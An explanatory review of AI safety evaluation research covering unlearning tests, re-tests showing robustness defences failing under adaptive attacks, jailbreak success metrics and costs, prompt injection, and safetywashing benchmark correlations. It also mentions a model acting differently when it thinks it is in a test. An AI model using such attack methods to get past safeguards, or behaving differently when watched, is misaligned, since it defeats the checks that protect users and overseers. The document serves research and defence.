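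Researchers still follow the practice that all these critics object to. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods for AI agents, researchers who change a model's weights to remove knowledge assume that question-and-answer tests are enough to reveal what remains. Methods that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model runs do less damage to its general abilities, but may only suppress what it says.

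### Leaving the data out from the start

A developer can avoid the question of hidden knowledge by removing hazardous text before training. This produces the model that the strict definition uses as its standard, one retrained without the hazardous text, so it cannot hold traces of documents that were not in its training data. Researchers have long known of this option but often set it aside. Deeb and Roger call it impractical to filter such large datasets and train again. Li and colleagues object that attackers could put the information back with further training.

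O'Brien and colleagues address the second objection in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They claim in the subtitle that filtering "builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight LLMs", meaning models whose weights anyone can download. This claim is bolder than the one Li and colleagues made for RMU because it covers the attackers they had excluded. It is also easier to test, because evaluators can compare how much further training filtered, unlearned and untreated models need to reach a given level of hazardous knowledge.

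Filtering would still have limits, whatever such a test showed. Filters miss some documents, and a model may infer part of what was left out. A user can also paste a dangerous document into the prompt, and then it matters little whether the model had read it before. Filtering also can't remove knowledge from models that developers have already trained, which is the main reason to want unlearning to work.

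Even so, a filtered model could settle much of the dispute over unlearning tests, because it provides the missing control. Suppose an unlearned model scores 30% on hazardous questions, and 58% after some further training. A filtered model of the same design scores 28%, and 36% after the same training. The filtered model had no hidden knowledge to recover, so its eight-point gain is roughly what the further training teaches. The other 20 points of the unlearned model's gain come from knowledge that unlearning had hidden. If both models had gained eight points, the result would have supported the claim that unlearning removed the knowledge. Few unlearning papers have attempted this comparison.

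## Do robustness papers show protection against a determined attacker?

Most robustness papers don't show protection against a determined attacker. They usually test a defence against attacks that existed before it. When other researchers attack it with knowledge of how it works, it usually fails. Three re-evaluations published between 2018 and 2025 covered 34 defences, and only two performed as claimed. Newer evidence supports the narrower claim that the best safeguards on commercial chatbots can make an attack require hours of expert work or thousands of dollars.

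### Tiny changes to pictures

Research on adversarial robustness grew out of a 2013 discovery about image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "stop sign". Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to see made good classifiers give wrong answers. Dozens of papers then proposed defences, and many presented them as security for self-driving cars, malware filters or face recognition.

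Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, compared these motivations with the tests. Well over fifty papers used the same rules. The attacker gets a randomly chosen picture and may add any change δ that satisfies

‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the limit. Some papers measure size by the largest change to any single value in the picture (the ℓ∞ norm). Others take the square root of the sum of the squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). The defence's score is its accuracy after the attacker has done the worst these rules allow.

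Real attackers don't limit themselves to undetectable changes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. A spammer writes the message from scratch, and a person who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the video visibly, because the viewers don't mind. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with an undetectable change, and found no convincing example.

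Some defences might make a system less secure. Many of them lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, which helps an attacker who submits ordinary pictures until the system gets one wrong. If a defence lowers ordinary accuracy from 95% to 87%, that attacker needs about 8 tries on average instead of 20. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the leading defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. When they allowed large, visible changes that left the digit readable, its accuracy fell to 0%.

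Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues proposed the small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to grade. A change smaller than ε should never alter what a picture shows, so the right answer stays the same and nobody has to label the altered pictures. The three researchers hoped a solution would carry over to other problems, but according to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions have not.

Goodfellow, who is also an author of the critique, disagreed with parts of it. In a section of his own, he argued that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and reliably. He added in a footnote that research on small changes can reveal basic weaknesses of neural networks, with later consequences for security. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives another reason for such work. A classifier that outperforms people on ordinary pictures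 can do no better than guessing under attack, so robustness measures progress that ordinary accuracy misses. These are good reasons to study tiny changes, but they don't support a claim that a defence would protect a car.

### A claim that matches its proof

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presents a method that turns any classifier into a more stable one. The paper's evidence fully supports its claim about small changes to the input.

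1. Add random noise to every value in the picture, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Have the original classifier label the noisy copy, and repeat this many times with new noise.
3. Return the most frequent label.

Let *p*A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most frequent label, and *p*B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an ℓ2 size below

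*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

can alter the answer. *R* is called the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ is 0.5, *p*A is 0.99 and *p*B is 0.01, then *R* is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof is easiest to follow with two categories. Changing the picture by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the right label with probability *p*A before the shift, the one that does worst after it still gives the right label with probability

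Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a change of size 1.0 leaves at least 63% of the noisy copies with the right label, so the majority label stays the same. At 1.16 that minimum falls to 50%, and the majority is no longer guaranteed. Cohen and colleagues also proved that *p*A and *p*B alone can't justify a larger radius.

If each value in the picture runs from 0 to 1, a change of size 1.0 could move one value from its minimum to its maximum, or move 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. Even a change of size 1.16, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, would move each value by less than one step.

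Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of photographs that the classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that the label stays the same within the given radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
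| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The theorem is exact, but applying it requires estimating *p*A, which nobody can calculate exactly for a neural network. The team estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. The accuracies come from 500 pictures, so the 49% has a margin of error of about four points either way. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds.

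The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It doesn't cover changes beyond the radius, such as a sticker or a bag over the sign, or many rotations and crops. It guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a certified radius too. When the program uses a limited number of noisy copies, an attacker may be able to make it decline to answer. The abstract gives the norm, the radius and the accuracy, and makes no claim about cars or filters.

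### Three rounds of re-testing

Most defences have no proof of robustness, so researchers have to test them by attacking them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-tested nine defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen more. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences of language models.

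| Re-evaluation | Defences tested | Held up | Examples of earlier and later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 9, for images | 2 | Accuracy under attack fell from 80% to 30%, and from 46% to 9% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13, mostly for images | 0 | Accuracy under attack fell from 50% to 0.16%, from about 57% to 43.9%, and from 30% to 11% |
| Nasr and colleagues | 12, for language models | 0 | Attack success rose from as low as 1% to over 95%, and from 2% to 96% |

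Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three papers, so they are not fully independent. The attacks are easy to check, though, because each one either works or fails. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defences. One team didn't reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

#### Image defences, 2018 and 2020

The 2018 study is the best guide to how common the problem was, because its sample was close to complete. It covered nine papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed without proof that their methods could withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues completely defeated six of the methods and partly defeated a seventh. One of the six had been proposed as a way to detect attacks and was not intended as a defence.

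Seven of the nine defences had the same weakness. Attack programs usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the picture most increases the model's error. These defences made the gradient useless, sometimes by accident, so the standard programs failed, but a different program could still find the classifier's mistakes. One team had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and reduced the accuracy of that team's defence from 32.8% to zero.

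Careful readers could have noticed some of these problems in the original papers. The defence with 80% accuracy in the table got that score against an attacker with full access, but in the same paper it got only 67% against attacks prepared on another model. An attacker with full access can do everything that a less informed one can, so the team had not found the best attack. Gilmer and colleagues call this pattern "hardness inversion" and treat it as a sign of an incomplete test.

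Both defences that held up used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. One kept 47% accuracy. The paper on the other claimed only 16%, against changes to the input half as large, because its tests used a strong attack. This made the defence look worse than its rivals, most of which later fell to 9% or less against larger changes.

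By 2020 nearly all new papers on defences included an adaptive evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen defences they chose. Many teams had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without considering what would defeat their own. Others had run an attack for too few steps, or aimed it at a goal that could be met without fooling the whole system. The tools for better tests already existed, and each successful attack was simpler than the one in the paper that proposed the defence.

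"Circumvented" covers quite different outcomes in this study. The defence that fell to 0.16% was useless against a good attack, and worse than adversarial training alone. The one that fell to 43.9% added only about one point to the same model's score without it (42.5%), compared with roughly 14 in the original paper. A third, which fell from 50% to 32%, seems to have weakened the adversarial training it was combined with, since that training alone gives over 40%. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the underlying ideas may still have merit.

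#### Defences for language models, 2025

Nasr and colleagues found that testing became less rigorous when the field moved to language models. Many researchers tested their defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or ran general-purpose attack programs without adapting them. The twelve defences included special instructions in the prompt, extra training and separate filters. Some aimed to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page to make an AI system act against its user.

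Attack success exceeded 90% for most of the twelve defences. The most resistant filter still failed 71% of the time. Attacks on another defence succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

More than 500 people also competed to break the defences. On a selected set of cases, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. In each case, at least one person eventually succeeded, but this doesn't show that a typical participant could.

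The original and later figures therefore measure different things. The original ones show how often a defence stops known attacks, which may be what a company needs to know about casual misuse. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether any attack works, and deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power. They accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. Their results refute the claim that these defences are robust, but don't show how many resources an attack would require.

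### How many attempts does the attacker get?

Robustness papers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack works. A rate measured with one attempt per request says little about an attacker who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

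If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 400. The model is equally safe in all these cases, and only the number of attempts differs.

The calculation assumes that every request has the same chance of success. Suppose a tenth of the requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the rest have none. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on only about 10% of the requests. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper gives only the average. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the probability vary between requests when it estimates the risk from many attempts. A real attacker also learns from failures, so both calculations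 may underestimate the risk.

An attack's reported success rate also depends on how success is counted. *The Great Pretender* (2026) contrasts counting requests for which at least one attempt works with counting only those for which every attempt works. If an attack works half the time, three attempts give a success rate of 87.5% by the lenient rule and 12.5% by the strict one. The lenient rule is right for an attacker who needs a recipe once, while the strict rule fits one who needs the attack to work every time.

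Repeated attempts can also make a defence look worse than it is. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, 100 attempts will produce at least one false "success" for about 63% of requests, even if no attack gets past the defence. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by checking their successful attacks by hand.

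Some researchers now include the attacker's effort in the score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit to attacks that need more queries, because the usual rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that uses up the whole budget. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort per request by the success rate to get the cost of one success, then compares that cost with and without the defence:

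robustness index = cost per success with the defence / cost per success without it.

Suppose attackers spend 10 queries per request on an undefended model and succeed half the time, so each success takes an average of 20 queries. With a defence, they spend 40 queries per request and succeed a tenth of the time, so each success takes 400. The index is the ratio of the two, which is 20. The index is closer to what a company wants to know, but it still depends on which attack the researchers used, and a better attack could bring it down to 1.

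*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety. Ulurmak and Kurban note that jailbreak success depends on the threat model, the number of attempts, the judge and the defence's settings. They recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance, because otherwise a team proposing an attack can keep trying until the success rate is high, and a team proposing a defence can stop early.

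### Why language models are harder to test

The image papers set unrealistic rules for attacks, but it was clear whether an attack had succeeded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this is no longer clear with language models. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image produces a wrong label. With a chatbot, the attacker may write anything, and the attack succeeds if the answer is "harmful", which has no formal definition. Some attacks that count as successes by this standard are trivial, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text that the attacker already has.

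Searching for the worst-case attack is also harder with text than with images. A program can improve an attack on an image through many tiny changes, but it has to change text a word at a time, and people still find better attacks than programs do. Defenders therefore can't easily generate strong attacks to train or test against.

Judges also introduce errors, and some count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful. If a developer builds a filter that resembles the judge, the defence will get a nearly perfect score while missing everything the judge misses. Companies update their chatbots without notice, so another team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

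Rando and colleagues argue that models' average behaviour has improved but their worst-case behaviour barely has. They are responding to the view that research is harder because it has finally turned to real security problems, and that newer models are plainly more difficult to attack. They recommend that authors say whether a paper is about real security or scientific understanding, and that those seeking understanding work on small, well-defined problems. Gilmer and colleagues had also asked authors to state their motives, but mainly to stop them from presenting a toy problem as a security problem.

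The position paper's title makes a stronger claim than the paper supports. The abstract says only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress", and the evidence is a set of case studies of why progress is hard to measure. The case studies give good reason to distrust many reported gains, but they don't show that there has been no progress.

### Defences that raised the cost

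The clearest signs of progress come from people who attack commercial systems and record the effort it takes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's experts found one in every system they tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier.

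In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, reports that the time needed to jailbreak a model rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The protection is selective, with jailbreaks taking about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the 40-fold increase as a change "between model generations", but AISI limits the finding to certain models and kinds of request. The announcement does add that every system remains vulnerable and that protection varies between companies.

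In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the same team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. Six hours of expert work would deter most casual users, but it would hardly stop an equally skilled group planning a serious attack.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a defence that did better. A classifier that uses little compute screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. The system refused only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use.

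If successes came at a constant rate, none in 1,700 hours would imply an average of at least about 570 hours per success, with 95% confidence. Attackers learn and share methods, so the real average could be lower. The claim is also only about universal jailbreaks, so an attack that got full answers to seven of the eight questions would not count against it, although one answer may be enough for someone with a single aim. Within those limits, the result is far better evidence than a low success rate on a fixed list of old attacks.

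FAR.AI, an independent research organization, compared four leading models under identical conditions in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found large differences between companies. It found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000, but it did break xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs for the four models differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

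The methods paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), defines the cost as the expected spending before an attacker finds one jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in a domain. The estimate depends on the price of each query, how often attacks in the test pool succeed, and how efficiently the attacker discards bad ones. The paper rates protection as weak if the cost is below $500 and strong if it is above $5,000. These definitions make the claim easy to interpret, but the estimate covers only attacks in the pool. An attacker with a new idea might spend less, and $14,000 is not much money for a criminal organization or a government.

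Academic defences have less evidence behind them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents a detector and tests it against three kinds of attack designed to evade it. At most 19% of those attacks both worked and escaped detection, compared with an average of 74% for earlier defences. Testing against adaptive attacks is the right approach, but the tests used Llama 2, an old model, and one basic attack method. Most of the thirteen defences that failed in 2020 had also survived adaptive attacks by their own developers, so outside researchers need to attack this detector too.

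Developers often combine several defences and hope that one will catch what another misses. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. A determined attacker will look for attacks that both filters miss. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tests such combinations against an attacker who knows the defence. The team lacked the resources to run an adaptive attack on one of the defences, and the paper marks that result as an exception.

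## Do safety benchmarks measure safety or general ability?

It depends on the benchmark. In a 2024 study, models that did well on tests of general ability also tended to do well on about half of the safety benchmarks. This wasn't true of the others, which included tests of resistance to jailbreaks, and on a few of them the most capable models did worst. Studies of newer models have also found both kinds of benchmark. A high correlation with general ability suggests that developers can raise the safety score by building a more capable model, so a higher score is weak evidence that they improved safety in particular. The benchmark may still measure something relevant to safety.

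### How to measure the overlap

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the overlap in four steps.

1. Record the scores of a set of models on tests of general ability. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Rescale the scores on each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate.
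3. Find the first principal component, which is the set of weights whose weighted sum of scores varies most from model to model. That sum is the model's capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and by safety score, with higher always meaning safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

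If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, *n* is the number of models and there are no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here is an invented example with four models, three ability tests and three safety tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Common sense | Capability score | Truthfulness | Jailbreak resistance | Avoiding flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
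| A | 40 | 10 | 60 | −2.3 | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 70 | −0.1 | 42 | 55 | 80 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.2 | 40 | 80 | 85 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 75 | 2.2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The weights for the three ability tests are about 0.58, 0.59 and 0.56. Model A's rescaled scores are −1.34, −1.07 and −1.63, which gives a capability score of about −2.3. The truthfulness and capability rankings differ only in that B and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The correlation with capability is 0 for jailbreak resistance and −0.8 for avoiding flattery.

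Four models are far too few for a real study, since one in six random orderings would match the capability ranking at least this well. Even with 26 unrelated models, chance alone would often produce correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.4 low, so many of their low correlations are hard to distinguish from zero.

### Results by area

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
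|---|---|---|
| Alignment with users' preferences | MT-Bench (graded conversations) | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena (users vote for the better of two answers) | 0.62 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems more able than their supervisors) | GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 0.89 |
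| Ethics | ETHICS (recognizing moral considerations) | 0.82 |
| | MACHIAVELLI (harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures) | −0.50 |
| | Sycophancy (repeating the user's opinion) | −0.67 |
| Bias | Three tests of stereotypes and unequal treatment | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Robustness | ANLI and AdvGLUE (fixed sets of tricky or altered text) | 0.82 and 0.66 |
| | Three kinds of jailbreak | −0.43 to −0.28 |
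| Weapons knowledge | WMDP (fewer right answers count as safer) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

Ren and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.68 between ability tests. Using that figure as the comparison makes some safety benchmarks look more like ability tests than they are, because each benchmark is correlated with a combined score, which is less noisy than a single test. That combined score, the first component, explained 71% of the variance, so a typical ability test has a correlation of about √0.71 = 0.84 with it. TruthfulQA's correlation is close to 0.84, but Chatbot Arena's is well below it.

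GPQA is a set of hard questions for studying oversight, specifically how people might get reliable answers from systems that know more than they do. As expected, more capable models answer more of the questions correctly, but that correlation doesn't show whether a method of supervision works on them.

Among the ethics benchmarks, the one that tested moral knowledge tracked capability, while those that tested behaviour did not. Ren and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be general but warn against relying on it without measuring. Robustness shows why, since the arguments for treating it as separate from ability apply equally to altered text and to jailbreaks, yet the results for the two were very different. Image benchmarks split in the same way. Accuracy on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under the small, deliberate changes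 used in adversarial research had a correlation of −0.42.

Safety scores on WMDP, the benchmark that many unlearning papers use, had a strong negative correlation with general ability because more capable models know more about dangerous subjects. A developer therefore can't improve the score just by making the model more capable.

Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and here the result depended on the formula. For a model that is right with probability *p* and states confidence *c*, the Brier score, in a simple form, is

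(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

and lower is better. The first term is the calibration error. The second falls as a model that is right more than half the time becomes more accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and says so is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. One that is right 90% of the time but always claims certainty is overconfident, yet scores 0.10. Across language models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based only on the first term. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, whose accuracy stays roughly the same.

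### Two senses of "safetywashing"

The term "safetywashing" is older than this use of it. Scholl (2022) proposed it in a forum post, *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, to describe people and companies that misleadingly present their work as better for AI safety than it is. One reader replied that people in AI ethics had been using the term in 2018. In this sense, it is a criticism of conduct, and people still disagree about whether it implies an intent to mislead.

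Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The correlations they report between benchmark scores and capability show which benchmarks make this easy, but a high correlation across a set of models doesn't show that anyone misled anybody. For example, the bias benchmark BBQ asks ambiguous questions, where a biased model may fall back on a stereotype, and clear ones, where the text contains the answer. The clear questions are there for comparison, and scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported scores on the clear questions as a safety metric for its Gemma models, which a company could do without any intent to deceive.

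### Objections and replies

A benchmark can track capability and still measure something that matters for safety. For example, a medical chatbot that makes fewer dosing errors because it knows more pharmacology is safer. Ren and colleagues are inconsistent about this. In their methods section, they write that a high correlation with capability means a benchmark probably measures capability rather than a distinct safety property. Later they allow that such a benchmark may measure a real safety property, but argue that safety researchers should work on something else because the property will probably improve anyway as models become more capable. The second position is easier to defend, but it is advice about where to spend effort and doesn't settle whether the benchmark is valid. It also doesn't imply that more capable models are safer overall, as the WMDP results show.

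In a comment on the companion forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), shash42 pointed out that the correlations describe past models. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, which could produce a correlation even if capability doesn't improve safety. If developers began to use unlearning on their most capable models, WMDP's correlation could become positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training.

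The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not last, but defended them as a practical way to start identifying which problems will persist as models grow. adamk wrote that the method makes most sense when all the models come from the same family or had similar training. The post also notes that TruthfulQA had been less correlated with scale among weaker models, and predicts a similar change for sycophancy.

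Another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked why a diagram in the paper paired correlation with slope, the number of points by which the safety score rises for each unit of capability. For an ordinary correlation *r*,

slope = *r* × (spread of safety scores / spread of capability scores).

Slope therefore adds information about how much the safety scores vary. Suppose two benchmarks both have a correlation of 0.9 with capability, but models score between 50 and 52 on one and between 30 and 80 on the other. Only the second would let a developer claim a large safety gain for a more capable model. On the first, a method that added ten points would stand out whatever the correlation. In reply, adamk agreed that it would be more natural to discuss the variation in scores, and added that a small spread usually, but not always, makes a benchmark harder to misuse.

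Shash42 also asked why the team hadn't averaged the ability tests. Principal components give more weight to tests that separate models better, but adamk expected an average to give similar results. It would in the invented example above, where the weights are nearly equal. Both methods have a more serious problem. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component of benchmark scores is often a proxy for a model's size. Ren and colleagues' own figures are consistent with this, since the capability score for base models, which have had no chat training, had a correlation of 0.965 with the computing power used in training. A safety benchmark might therefore track the capability score partly because the developers who can afford large models also do more safety training.

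### Newer models

The 2024 figures come from models that are now old. In the broadest later test, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave reliable rankings. Benchmarks on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability tests than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with ability was negative. Tests of refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) were clear exceptions. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

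Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks on the same stated subject often ranked models differently. For bias and refusal, some correlations between such benchmarks were close to zero or negative. Two teams could therefore both claim to have measured bias and disagree about which model is less biased. Both tests could still be sound, because "bias" covers many things. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge also tended to rank models similarly, and sharing this kind of judge predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did.

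In one of their examples, accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. This matters because, as Desai and colleagues note, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

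For AI agents, the results depend heavily on the scoring rule and the choice of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four agent-safety benchmarks with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its usual score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, while the share of safe records that a model correctly passed had one of only 0.16. F1 gives no direct credit for recognizing safe records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

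F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With π at 0.527, that is 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

The same study shows that small samples can mislead. Among seven models, those that were better at recognizing safe records seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Resistance to jailbreaks correlated with knowledge at 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41, while Ren and colleagues found negative values. The attacks and models were different, so this isn't clear evidence of a trend, but it is a good reason not to treat the 2024 figures as permanent.

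*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models misuse dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with the vote-based Elo ratings from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark.

### What a score entitles a paper to claim

A low correlation with capability isn't enough to make a benchmark valid, since a list of random numbers would have one too. *Measuring what Matters* examines the whole chain of reasoning from a concept to a score. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down by keyword, automated screening and manual checks, and had 29 experts code the remaining 445. All 445 introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, and about 8% were about alignment.

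The reviewers found that 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Agreement between reviewers was moderate (0.52 on a kappa-type scale, for the 46 papers that two people coded), so the exact percentages are uncertain. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some that those companies use to support safety claims.

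The reviewers use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example. They consider it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but want more evidence before treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general. By the same standard, a high TruthfulQA score supports the claim that a model repeats few of the misconceptions in the test, but not the claim that it is honest, because a model can have the correct information and still output something false.

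When a paper claims that a new method improves safety, the best test compares the same model with and without the method and checks that its general ability hasn't changed. The correlation between safety scores and general ability across models then matters much less. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring this check would last once a benchmark became popular. In earlier research on blurred and damaged images, some researchers proposed scores that corrected for general ability, but the field gradually moved away from them.

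Claims that a new model is safer than an old one need a different check, because general ability has usually changed too. One option is to estimate how much of the safety gain would be expected from the change in capability. In the invented table, the best-fitting line for truthfulness is about 43 + 6.5 × capability score, so a new model with a capability score of 3 should get about 63. If it gets 64, it beats model D's 60, but only by about as much as its greater ability predicts. If it gets 75, something else probably helped, and its developers have a reason to credit their safety work if they can rule out other explanations, such as test questions in the training data.

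## Is it wrong to motivate a paper with a benefit it does not test?

It is usually fine to motivate a paper with an untested benefit, as long as the authors make clear that they haven't tested it. Few papers could be published if each had to demonstrate its final use, and readers need to know why a team chose its question. This becomes a problem when people mistake the hoped-for benefit for a finding, or when a research programme runs for years without anyone checking whether the hope was justified.

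### The case for untested motivations

Authors explain in the introduction why they chose a question and report in the results what they found. If they left out their reasons, readers would have less to check, since readers can criticize a theory of impact only if the authors state it.

Most papers are also one step in a longer research programme. Suppose a method will reduce harm only if five things are true, and each has a 50% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An experiment that raises the first chance to 90% raises the chance of all five to almost 6%. That is progress, even though the experiment didn't test the benefit, which remains unlikely.

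Sometimes nobody can test the benefit yet. Anthropic used steering, already a familiar technique, to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from acting as if it were in a test. Earlier work on steering could not have tested this use, because the models of the time barely showed the behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, notes that researchers had theorized about evaluation awareness for many years but had seen only minor signs of it before 2025.

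Richard, a commenter on that post, argues more generally that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will change the world. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years.

These examples are a biased sample, because few people remember the curious researchers whose questions led nowhere. Newton's theory also passed tests, such as predicting the motions of the planets, long before most of its practical uses existed. So authors need not test a benefit that may come much later, but they still need to test the finding. And if nobody can foresee the benefits of basic research, authors have little basis for promising a specific one, such as detecting deception. They could more safely write that they want to understand how models work and that this understanding may prove useful.

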